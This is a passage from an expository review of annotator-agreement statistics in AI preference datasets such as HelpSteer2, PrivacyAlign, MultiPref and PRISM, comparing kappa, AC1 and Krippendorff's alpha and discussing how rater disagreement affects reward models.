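Tuning raised the winning score slightly. In the NeurIPS version, Wang and colleagues say they searched for the mix of the five attributes that scored best on RewardBench, but using helpfulness alone lowered the score by only one percentage point. In October 2024, a model trained on both the helpfulness scores and the direct preferences reached 94.1%, again the top score at the time. By 2025, Wang and colleagues considered RewardBench nearly saturated and no longer relevant for top models, and moved to harder tests.

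These results are strong evidence that the labels contain useful information about which responses are better, but only weak evidence that filtering helped, because HelpSteer2 also had stronger models writing the responses, more varied prompts and several raters per response. Training one model on the filtered labels and another on all of them would be a more direct test.

The results are even weaker evidence of reliability. A reward model can learn from labels on which people often disagree, because errors in different directions partly cancel out over thousands of examples. Benchmarks also tend to use pairs with a clear winner, and filtering leaves mostly such pairs. NVIDIA's own validation sets come from the filtered data, so they also leave out the most contested comparisons.

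RewardBench has an optional section with test questions from older preference datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data and OpenAI's summaries. The model that scored 92.0% overall scored only 67.4% on this section. Wang and colleagues left it out of the main score, partly because some competing models had been trained on the same datasets and because they suspected errors in the labels. Both objections are fair, but a reward model can still lead a benchmark and fail to match about a third of the choices made by other groups of people.

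### Reliability of the procedure

A dataset's retained labels can be highly consistent even if the procedure that produced them is unreliable. Consistency is how close the retained labels are to each other, and reliability is how well a new group of raters, with the same instructions and filters, would reproduce the final labels. If five people guess on every comparison and the developer keeps three matching labels for each, the retained labels are perfectly consistent. But if five new people guess on the same comparisons, their final labels will match the old ones only half the time.

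NVIDIA could measure the reliability of its procedure by sending a few hundred responses to a second, independent set of raters and putting their labels through the same filters. It could then compare the two sets of final scores and count how many responses passed the filters both times. A response that passes once and fails once suggests that the filtering result depends on who rated it.

The initial figures allow a rough estimate of how much averaging improves reliability without removing any responses or raters. If raters are interchangeable and their errors are independent, the average of three scores has a reliability of 3k / (1 + 2k), where k is the reliability of a single score. Using the initial 0.465 as k gives 0.72, so averages from two separate groups of three raters should agree to about that degree.

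## PrivacyAlign and Rubric-Calibrated Preferences: which coefficient to report

A developer can also change how reliable a dataset looks by choosing a different coefficient, even if the question and labels stay the same. The effect is easy to trace in two 2026 papers that report several statistics on the same labels. The statistics differ most for yes-or-no questions that raters nearly always answer the same way.

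### Leaks and omissions in PrivacyAlign

AI agents that write messages for a user can read the user's email and files, and may reveal too much of what they find. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 599 people on Prolific about 1,350 pairs of such messages. Raters marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted information the task needed. They also chose the better message in each pair or called a tie.

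Raters agreed about equally often on all three questions, but kappa was far lower for omissions:

- Preferences: 78.1% agreement, kappa 0.606
- Leaks: 78.4% agreement, kappa 0.558
- Omissions: 75.8% agreement, kappa 0.120

Kappa depends on the base rate, the share of labels that are "yes". Raters marked an omission only 16.5% of the time. Two people marking omissions at random at that rate would agree on 72.4% of messages (0.165² + 0.835²). The observed 75.8% is only 3.4 points higher, out of a possible 27.6, so kappa is 0.12. In the training data, 57.6% of the leak labels were "yes", which gives a chance agreement of 51.2% and a kappa of 0.56. These calculations pool all raters' labels, as Scott's pi does, so alpha would be practically the same.

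For preferences, the published figures imply a chance agreement of 44.4%, which is below one half because a tie is a third possible label. Raters probably agreed more often than they would have on random pairs, because the researchers kept only pairs on which most AI judges agreed about the better message.

Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa for omissions largely to the base rate. Their arithmetic is right, but kappa can be high even when a label is rare. If every rater had marked omissions in the same 16.5% of messages, kappa would be 1.

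With two labels and interchangeable raters, kappa is the probability that a second rater says "yes" when the first did, minus the probability that the second says "yes" when the first did not. These probabilities are 81.3% and 25.5% for leaks, but 26.7% and 14.5% for omissions, so one rater's omission label poorly predicts another's. One reason, according to Tamber and colleagues, is that raters never saw the emails and files the agent had read, and judged omissions largely by what the other message contained.

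PrivacyAlign left the omission labels out when training a reward model because too few were positive. Training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with that reward model reduced leaks from 74.6% to 46.8% of test messages but raised omissions of needed information from 41.2% to 59.3%, according to AI judges.

### One agreement rate, two coefficients

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, studied search results instead of chatbot responses, but their labels pose the same problem. The AI company Cohere paid 46 contractors with degrees in the relevant subjects to answer four questions about each document. The strictest was whether the document fully resolved the query on its own. Raters gave a yes-or-no answer of "yes" only 11.8% of the time. Across all yes-or-no answers, kappa was 0.411, and AC1, a coefficient proposed by the statistician Kilem Gwet, was 0.846.

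Both coefficients have the form (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is observed agreement and c is agreement expected by chance. Only c differs. If p is the share of "yes" labels, then:

- for kappa, c = p² + (1 − p)² = 0.792
- for AC1, c = 2p(1 − p) = 0.208

Solving for a gives 87.7% from the kappa and 87.8% from the AC1, which match within rounding. The raters agreed on about 88% of the answers, and the kappa (0.41) and AC1 (0.85) differ only because they define chance agreement differently.

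The table applies both definitions to the labels from the two papers.

| Label | Share of "yes" | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Second rater says "yes" if the first did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyAlign: leak | 57.6% | 78.4% | 0.56 | 0.58 | 81% |
| PrivacyAlign: omission | 16.5% | 75.8% | 0.12 | 0.67 | 27% |
| Search results: fully resolves the query | 11.8% | about 88% | 0.41 | 0.85 | 48% |

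The omission labels are more reliable than the leak labels by AC1, although raters agreed less often about omissions. Two people who each marked omissions at random 16.5% of the time would have an AC1 of 0.62, close to the actual raters' 0.67. In the last row, "yes" is even rarer, yet kappa is more than three times as high, which also weakens the base-rate explanation for PrivacyAlign.

When the two labels are equally common, both definitions put chance agreement at 50%, and the coefficients are equal. The choice of coefficient therefore hardly matters when raters must pick between two responses shown in random order. It does matter for safety flags and rule violations, and for preferences recorded by which model won when one model usually wins.

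The choice of coefficient also matters when raters can call a tie. With three labels, AC1's chance agreement is half of one minus kappa's chance agreement, or 27.8% for the PrivacyAlign preferences. Their AC1 would be about 0.70, compared with a kappa of 0.61, even though raters seem to have called a tie only about 6% of the time.

Meta's Llama 2 paper (2023), an earlier example from preference data, reported AC2, the version of Gwet's coefficient for ordered scales. Three raters compared each pair of responses on a seven-point scale. AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lower when the models being compared were similar in quality. Readers cannot convert these figures to alpha without knowing how often raters used each point on the scale. For the search documents, which raters graded from 0 to 4, AC2 was 0.630 and alpha was 0.571.

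### The paradox behind AC1

Researchers who prefer AC1 often cite a 1990 paper by Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti on what is now called the kappa paradox, in which raters agree on nearly everything but kappa is low. In an extreme example from *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, yet kappa was 0.00 for both. Kappa is exactly 0 if one rater gives every model the same score and the other departs from it once. If both raters give every model that same score, the formula divides zero by zero, so the second 0.00 is a convention.

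Gwet considers it unrealistic to calculate chance agreement as Scott's pi does, as though all ratings were independent. *Do Not Force Agreement* (Feng and Zhao, 2016) explains that AC1 instead calculates it by multiplying the probability that two guessing raters agree, which is 1/2 with two labels, by the probability that a rating is a guess. Gwet estimates the second probability as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of ratings with one of the two labels. This estimate is 1 when the labels are evenly split and near 0 when almost all are the same. The reasoning is that evenly split labels suggest a hard task, on which people guess more.

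That last step is weak because labels can be evenly split when half the items really are positive, and lopsided when tired raters click "no" every time. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, which is an advantage when samples are small. It also cites a 2023 warning by Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model rather than repairing the same estimate.

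Reporting AC1 without kappa can also hide a problem. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video benchmark, had a second person check its quality-control decisions, most of which were "acceptable". For surgical videos, agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782. The paper describes its agreement as substantial to near-perfect, but if there were only two possible decisions, the surgical figures imply a kappa of about 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3, given the rounding of the percentage).

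Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) interpret the same pattern in the opposite way in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They tested whether AI judges gave the same verdict on a response after translation into other languages. Two judges were 99.89% consistent about whether the response was a refusal, but with an alpha of 0.00. The set contained almost no refusals, so the researchers attribute the high percentage to the skewed labels rather than to reliable judging.

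### A test against known answers

*Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices* (Zhao, Liu and Deng, 2013) argues that the usual coefficients rest on implausible assumptions about raters. A later paper with the same first author illustrates these assumptions with two raters who each draw a marble from an urn. If the colors match, they label the item at random, and they judge it honestly only if the colors differ. Real raters try to answer correctly and guess only when the item is hard.

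That later paper, *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), tested the coefficients experimentally. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which answers were wrong. They assumed that raters agreed on the right answer by luck as often as they agreed on a wrong one, so they doubled the wrong agreements to get the true chance agreement. They then subtracted that from all agreements to get the "true reliability". From 9,950 pairs of ratings, they assembled 384 sessions of 100 pairs each, with the sessions differing in difficulty, number of categories and skew.

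True reliability averaged 0.555.

| Measure | Average value | Average error | Variation in true reliability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.685 | 0.130 | 84% |
| AC1 | 0.600 | 0.093 | 72% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.241 | 0.323 | 31% |

Pi and kappa performed as badly as alpha, which fell from 0.37 to 0.05 when the labels went from an even split to a 99-to-1 split, while true reliability barely changed. AC1 was instead too sensitive to the number of categories. It rose from 0.47 with two categories to 0.66 with eight, although the extra categories were largely empty and true reliability rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. AC1's chance term also had practically no correlation with task difficulty in the experiment, whereas Feng and Zhao had argued for AC1 in 2016 on the grounds that this term rises with difficulty.

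These results are less damaging to alpha than they look, because alpha measures how well one rater's label predicts another's, not what Zhao and colleagues call true reliability. Suppose each rater picks the right one of two answers with probability c. Two raters then agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², and subtracting twice the probability that both are wrong, 2(1 − c)², leaves 2c − 1. This is the share of items on which a rater knows the answer rather than guesses. When the labels are balanced, alpha is (2c − 1)², the square of this share. It is lower because predicting another rater's label is harder than matching the truth. The data fit this well. True reliability averaged 0.555, and given its spread between sessions, its square should average about 0.37. Alpha averaged 0.373 in the balanced two-category sessions.

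Alpha falls under skew for a similar reason. If only one of 100 items is truly positive and raters are right 78% of the time, each rater raises about 22 false alarms and usually finds the one real case. By the experiment's definition, their reliability is 0.56, the same as on balanced items. But alpha is about 0.02, because the items one rater flags are almost unrelated to those another flags. A developer who wanted to train a model on the flagged items would be right to worry about the low alpha.

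Zhao and colleagues suggest subtracting 0.15 from percent agreement as a crude estimate of reliability. This gives 0.61 for the omission labels in PrivacyAlign, but it also gives 0.57 for two people marking omissions at random at the same rate. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment's task, judging bars, does not represent all tasks. Nobody in the experiment could guess the skew in advance, whereas raters who know that violations are rare can agree often by saying "no" without reading.

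### Two meanings of reliability

The dispute has lasted partly because the two sides define reliability differently. Feng and Zhao mean the raters' ability to give consistent results. Raters who correctly say "no" to 99 easy items have shown that ability, so by their definition a coefficient near zero seems absurd.

Feng and Zhao quote Krippendorff's 2016 reply to an earlier paper by Feng, which defines reliability as "the ability to rely on data" when studying some phenomenon. On this view the data have to vary, because if nearly every item gets the same label, there is little evidence that the coders would have recognized an exception. Krippendorff had already proposed using alpha alongside two measures of how much information a sample contains about reliability, which are similar to the power of a statistical test. Feng and Zhao answer that the paradox persists even in data that meet Krippendorff's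 criteria for adequate information.

For preference data, Krippendorff's definition is usually more useful. A reward model learns from the differences between labels, so a developer needs to know whether other raters would reproduce those differences. AC1 gives credit for agreement on the common label, which may be deserved, but the model learns little from that agreement. AC1 is easier to justify for quality control, where the aim is to check that raters or an automated filter rarely make mistakes.

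When very few labels are positive, no coefficient is a good substitute for more data. With 14 items, a single disagreement can move kappa from close to 1 to 0.

### The reliability of panel labels

All these coefficients describe one rater's label. Many datasets instead release a panel label, such as the average of three scores, and averaging cancels some of the raters' errors. If a single label has reliability r, then r is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between items, and 1 − r is error. Averaging k independent raters divides the error by k:

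panel reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, published in 1910, and the same calculation gave the 0.72 for averages of three HelpSteer2 scores. Schmidt and colleagues report an alpha of 0.571 for one rater's grade and 0.802 for panel averages. They note that 0.571 is below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable. Three people reviewed each set of documents, and for three raters the formula gives 3 × 0.571 / (1 + 2 × 0.571) = 0.80. Documents received an average of 3.1 grades because some queries appeared in two sets.

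Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on 353 pairs of words whose similarity people had rated. They collected 13 new ratings per pair in each of two rounds. Single ratings from the two rounds had an alpha of 0.574, and averages of 13 had an alpha of 0.940, compared with the 0.946 that the formula predicts.

Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both single-rater reliability, which describes the labeling process, and panel reliability, which describes the data that people use. They leave open whether the customary thresholds should apply to panels. A project can raise panel reliability above .800 on almost any question by hiring enough raters, without making the instructions any clearer.

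The formula can also estimate how many raters a study needs. Three raters per message would give PrivacyAlign's leak labels a panel reliability of 0.79, but the omission labels would need about 30 to reach 0.80. Entering the AC1 of 0.67 would wrongly suggest that two were enough. The formula works for intraclass correlations, which alpha with squared distances closely matches, but not for AC1.

The formula works only for averages, but preference datasets often use majority votes. Wong and Paritosh knew of no coefficient for the reliability of a majority vote. The assumptions used earlier for reward models show why one is hard to find. Suppose raters agree 63% of the time, for an alpha of 0.26. The formula gives 0.51 for the average of three raters. If all comparisons are equally contested, majority votes from two separate panels of three would have an alpha of 0.49. If some comparisons are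 unanimous and the rest are coin flips, alpha stays at 0.26.

### Numbers that make every coefficient available

Developers could avoid most of this dispute by publishing the counts behind the coefficient. With two possible labels and interchangeable raters, they need only report how often both raters said "yes", how often they disagreed and how often both said "no". For PrivacyAlign's omissions, these figures are about 4.4%, 24.2% and 71.4% of messages. Readers can use them to calculate percent agreement, the base rate, pi and AC1, as well as alpha if they know the total number of ratings. Cohen's kappa for two fixed raters also requires knowing how often each rater said "yes" when they disagreed.

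Percent agreement and the base rate contain the same information, if both come from the overlap sample and are reported to enough decimal places. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1, all measured before the annotators resolved their disagreements. Reporting all three is better than choosing only the highest, but reporting the few underlying counts would be simpler than reporting rounded coefficients.

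If there are more than two labels, readers need the full coincidence table so they can apply any distance between labels or merge categories. They cannot tell from the table how a majority vote would behave or who gave each label. They can compute every coefficient only if the paper releases the individual labels from before filtering, each with an item code and an anonymous rater code. If a paper has room for only one coefficient, alpha is the best default for preference data, reported with percent agreement and the share of each label.

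## MultiPref and the study of diverging preferences: disagreement as information

MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few preference datasets that include every rater's label. Researchers have used it to study why raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the fullest of these studies, concludes that most disagreement comes from differences in what raters like rather than from mistakes. If so, the standards of content analysis may be wrong for preference data.

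### Four labels for every comparison

MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons of responses to 5,323 prompts. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison, and *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. For their overall preference, raters said whether one response was clearly or slightly better than the other, or whether the two were tied. They also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).

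The release identifies raters by code. *RE-PO* (2025) counted 227 raters in the training file, while Zhang and colleagues report 189, recruited through Prolific. Either figure gives roughly 200 labels per rater.

MultiPref assumed that raters did not vary within each group (experts and crowdworkers), and left testing this to others. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of comparisons. On the 2,885 comparisons where each group agreed internally, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

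That 9.2% could arise by chance even if experts and crowdworkers have the same preferences. Suppose 82% of all raters prefer the same response in every comparison, and nobody calls a tie. If two pairs of raters are drawn from this pool and each pair is unanimous, the pairs will choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. A fair test would randomly split the four labels on each comparison into two pairs and check whether experts and crowdworkers differ more often than these random pairs do. MultiPref's individual labels make this easy.

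### How often preferences diverged

Zhang and colleagues studied MultiPref and the individual labels from HelpSteer2, including labels NVIDIA had left out of its release because of high disagreement. They called a comparison "diverging" if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. HelpSteer2 raters scored each response separately, so for that dataset they counted a one-point gap between the two scores as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

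| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters per comparison | 4 | 3–5 |
| Diverging | 39% | 24% |
| Raters significantly preferred opposite responses | 11% | 15% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The share of diverging comparisons depends partly on the number of raters. If 80% of people preferred the same response in every comparison, two raters would split on 32% of comparisons, three on 48% and four on 59%. Some of the gap between 39% and 24% could come from MultiPref's extra rater. The two kappas are easier to compare, though HelpSteer2's is lower than the 0.489 that NVIDIA reported for its raters' direct preferences, probably largely because subtracting two scores combines the errors in both.

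### What the raters disagreed about

To find the causes of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new comparisons from each dataset. A comparison could have several causes, so the categories' shares add up to about 160%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
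| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, so people could easily differ over which is better. The mix of causes of disagreement also depends on the prompts. Refusals caused many of the disagreements in MultiPref, which includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers, but few in HelpSteer2.

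The researchers also measured how well they agreed with each other, giving partial credit when two people's lists of causes overlapped. Alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Under Krippendorff's customary thresholds, codes with this level of agreement support tentative conclusions at best. The samples are also small, and with 50 to 100 comparisons, a share of 20% could easily be off by 8 to 11 percentage points.

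More seriously, none of the ten categories covers careless rating. "Errors" means mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which raters may miss or weigh differently. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text and did not ask the raters. If a rater had clicked at random on the necklace comparison, the coders would still have seen a long answer and a short one, and could have attributed the disagreement to length. They also coded only diverging comparisons. If 38% of the comparisons on which everyone agreed also had responses of very different length, length would explain little. The study gives good evidence that most diverging comparisons contain something to disagree about, but much weaker evidence that this is why the raters disagreed.

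### Reward models and AI judges pick a winner anyway

If people are split over two responses, a reward model should give them similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained models based on Llama 3 8B on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons. A model trained to predict the average helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 gave the two responses scores that differed by an average of 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. The average difference was 1.22 for diverging comparisons, about halfway between those figures, and 1.34 when raters significantly preferred opposite responses.

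The researchers also tested whether a small gap could identify the comparisons with significant disagreement. They used AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random contested comparison as more contested than a random agreed one, where chance is 0.5. All the models that give each response a single score fell below chance, at 0.400 to 0.494. Training the standard model on every rater's label instead of the majority's made it generally less confident, but no better at identifying contested comparisons.

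Their alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each response and learns to match the full spread of labels. It reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with nearly the same accuracy on individual labels as the standard model. Individual labels therefore contain some information that the majority label discards. But 0.615 is not far above chance, so such a model is a poor substitute for asking several people.

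Language models acting as judges had the same weakness. The table shows how often a judge declared a winner instead of a tie.

| Human labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences for opposite responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Declaring a winner is not always wrong, since a comparison that splits raters three to one counts as diverging but still has a majority. However, judges repeatedly favored the same side. When raters were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model would therefore score lower if its developer had deliberately chosen a cautious policy.

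Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks use only comparisons with high agreement. That would stop a benchmark from penalizing a model for following a defensible policy, but it would also hide how models handle contested requests. A separate score for contested comparisons would avoid both problems.

A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. Jha tested three newer open models on MultiPref, and all three matched the crowdworkers' majority more often than the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

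### The case against reliability standards

Findings like these support an argument that reliability standards do not suit preference data:

1. People can legitimately prefer different responses to the same prompt.
2. Low agreement therefore reflects differences between people, not errors.
3. A minimum level of agreement would therefore punish developers who recorded those differences honestly.

People clearly differ legitimately on at least some questions, such as whether they want a 53-word answer about necklaces. Content analysts have long recognized such questions. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, use a scale that James Potter and Deborah Levine-Donnerstein published in 1999. Manifest content, such as the number of times a name appears, is at one end, where disagreement means that somebody miscounted. Projective content, such as whether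 a remark is sexist, is at the other end, and people judge it from their own experience and beliefs. A single preference label can mix the two. For example, a rater comparing two answers about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril may judge both whether the drugs interact, which is a matter of fact, and how much detail the warning should contain, which is partly a matter of taste.

Researchers known as perspectivists go further and regard a label on a subjective question as one person's view. They want datasets to keep every view instead of merging them into one "gold" label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, summarize some of the evidence, including work by Aida Davani and colleagues in which models that preserved individual raters' views could outperform models trained on majority votes. Kraus and Kroll agree that disagreement is worth keeping,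 but criticize the most extreme form of perspectivism, in which no label is more valid than any other. Even when a question is subjective, some raters misread it or stop paying attention.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) object in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* to the assumption, shared by perspectivists and their opponents, that a label records a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on. People also form preferences on the spot, and may choose one option in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score.

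The argument is therefore weak where it attributes low agreement to legitimate differences, because at least four causes can produce the same alpha. These causes call for different responses.

| Cause of disagreement | Typical sign | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | A rater makes the same kind of choice in many comparisons, such as the shorter answer | Keep the labels and decide whose taste the model should follow |
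| Unclear task | Agreement rises when the question or prompt is clarified | Rewrite the instructions |
| Careless rating | A rater departs from the others even on easy comparisons, and from their own earlier answers | Retrain or remove the rater |
| Difference of values | Raters divide the same way on related topics, such as refusals | Keep the labels and report who the raters were |

These signs can overlap. Raters who define "helpful" in their own way can be as consistent as raters with a settled taste, but Ghafouri and colleagues would rewrite the question for the first group and might personalize the model for the second. *RE-PO* estimated how reliable each MultiPref rater was and found a large reliable group and a smaller group with lower estimates, whose labels it gave less weight. The smaller group could include both careless raters and careful raters with unusual tastes.

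Asking raters for their reasons could help explain why they disagree. In PreferRead, the re-annotation of Anthropic's helpfulness data, participants chose a reason such as "more accurate" or "more concise" after each judgment. If different priorities were the main cause of disagreement, people who gave different reasons should have disagreed more often. de Langis and colleagues found an association between reasons and agreement that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

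Nobody has yet measured how much of the disagreement in a large preference dataset comes from each cause. In many comparisons it plausibly reflects real differences between raters rather than error, but this is unproven for any whole dataset.

### Random and patterned disagreement

The cause of disagreement also affects how well a model learns from the labels. Reidsma and Carletta showed this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), using a simulation in which they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five labels, and varied how strongly the feature predicted the label. They then added errors to imitate human coders, trained a small neural network on 2,000 items, and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the labels with errors and the true labels.

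Random errors had little effect on the network, even at very low kappas. Its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy because some of its correct predictions were scored against wrong test labels.

In the other version, coders overused the least common label. The network learned to overuse it too, and the test labels counted some of these errors as correct. Measured accuracy was then higher than true accuracy whenever kappa fell below a certain level, which depended on how strongly the feature predicted the label. That level was about 0.55 when the relationship was very strong, within the range researchers usually tolerate when it was moderate or strong, and could be above 0.8 when it was weak. A dataset could therefore pass the customary threshold for kappa and still give a misleading test score.

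If preference raters chose the longer response whenever they were unsure, a reward model that favors length would also look accurate on held-out labels from the same raters.

Recent work confirms that reward models can tolerate a lot of random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models on 300,000 simulated comparisons, with noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. Performance still improved with more data along roughly the predicted curve, although in theory noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend appears. Two raters this noisy would agree on 55% to 66% of comparisons, close to the level in many human datasets.

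In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on the original labels scored 84.3% on RewardBench. The score fell to 80.4% when the researchers replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones, and to 75.7% when they replaced half. Systematic shifts in the preference ratings did less damage, with scores between 80.8% and 84.6%. The shifts imitated raters who use the scale differently and probably left most choices between responses unchanged, so this does not necessarily contradict Reidsma and Carletta's result, although it seems to be the opposite. RewardBench also has its own labels, so copying its raters' habits does not raise a model's score. Systematic patterns in the labels are most dangerous when they change which response is preferred and also appear in the test data.

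Real errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts and estimates that noise approaches 50% in some public datasets. Such estimates can include differences of taste, because they count every departure from a presumed correct preference as noise.

The simulation weakens the case against reliability standards. Disagreement that comes from taste or values follows a pattern, because a person who likes short answers will keep choosing them. A reward model trained on the pooled labels learns a mixture of tastes, weighted by how many labels each kind of person supplied. Users of the data therefore have a greater need to know about disagreement when it contains more information.

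Habits that all raters share are harder to detect, because they raise agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' choices in the same direction. Collecting more labels would average out raters' independent lapses but not a shift they shared. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but no evidence yet that such a shift happens.

### Reporting agreement without requiring it

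The objection is valid for thresholds. In the datasets described so far, no unfiltered agreement figure for choices between chatbot responses reaches an alpha of .667. Requiring that level would mostly reward developers for removing disagreement, as NVIDIA's filters did.

But asking researchers to report agreement is different from asking them to reach high agreement. Kraus and Kroll asked 80 people whether 50 questions to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer, and alpha was only 0.21. They published the figure, so readers can see how much people differed. They treated the spread of answers as information about their users and used the average answers to choose between two content filters.

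A low agreement figure could still put off buyers or reviewers who expect 0.8, which gives developers a reason to filter the data before measuring agreement. Releasing the unfiltered individual labels removes much of that incentive, since anyone could calculate the original agreement.

Individual labels also make it possible to look for causes of disagreement. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for a pattern by checking whether two coders' labels are related on the items where they disagree. This test does not work for a choice between two responses, because on those items one rater always picks A when the other picks B. A better test compares the rater's choices with a feature of the responses, such as length. Suppose a rater disagrees with others on 40 comparisons. If length played no part, the rater should have picked the shorter response in about 20 of them, and almost always between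 14 and 26. Picking it in 36 would be strong evidence of a preference for brevity. This test requires rater codes as well as individual labels.

Because MultiPref includes each rater's label, not just the majority label, researchers can also choose how to combine votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* trains on the share of raters who preferred each response and leaves out ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each response. If two MultiPref raters choose A and two call a tie, A's share is 100% by the first method and 75% by the second.

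Few datasets allow this kind of work. Jha tried to compare groups of raters in four datasets and succeeded in two, MultiPref and MT-Bench. The comparison failed in PRISM because only one participant rated each conversation, and in HelpSteer2 because the original release contained averaged scores without rater codes. Zhang and colleagues later arranged the release of HelpSteer2's individual annotations, which NVIDIA had already collected and paid for.

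## PRISM, Community Alignment and DICES: reporting who the raters are

PRISM has some of the most detailed rater profiles of any preference dataset, but it was one of the two datasets in which Jha could not compare groups of raters. Participants chose their own topics, so hardly any two people judged the same responses. Even with detailed rater profiles, then, a dataset may not show whether different kinds of people would judge the same response differently.

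### Three pools of raters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific. They matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries. Participants completed a survey about their background, values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. They then talked to some of the study's 21 language models and scored each reply on a slider, which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they could not see. A code links each person's profile to their conversations.

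For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired 3,603 raters in five countries through a data-labeling company to create the Community Alignment dataset. At each turn, raters chose the best of four responses, most of which a model had written to reflect different values. Raters started with ready-made prompts and then wrote their own. At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses to the ready-made prompts, and these judgments make up at least 11% of the dataset's 233,319 comparisons. The 15,000 people mentioned in the paper's abstract took part in a separate survey by the polling firm YouGov. MultiPref already had four raters per comparison, although the paper calls Community Alignment the first preference dataset in which several people judged the same prompt.

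DICES contains safety judgments, not preferences, but its design is better suited to comparing groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. Raters said whether each conversation was unsafe in various ways, answering yes, no or unsure. In the larger part, DICES-990, each rater judged some of the 990 conversations, while in DICES-350 every rater judged all 350.

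| | PRISM | Community Alignment | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, of whom 1,396 had conversations | 3,603 | 173 | 123, or 104 after quality checks |
| Where they live | 38 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | US, India | US |
| Attributes recorded | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, work, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence, stated values | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics, country | Age, gender, education, country | Age, gender, ethnicity |
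| Raters per item | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 sets of responses | About 70 | All |
| Labels linked to individual raters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The attributes for DICES-990 are the four that *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people, uses to group its raters.

The final pool can differ a lot from the one a developer set out to recruit. Zhang, Milli and colleagues wanted equal numbers of men and women, but 69% of their Indian raters were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The researchers recruited a second wave of raters and marked out subsets, totaling 2,215 people, that roughly match each country's age, gender and ethnic mix. They could not match education, partly because every rater needed some English.

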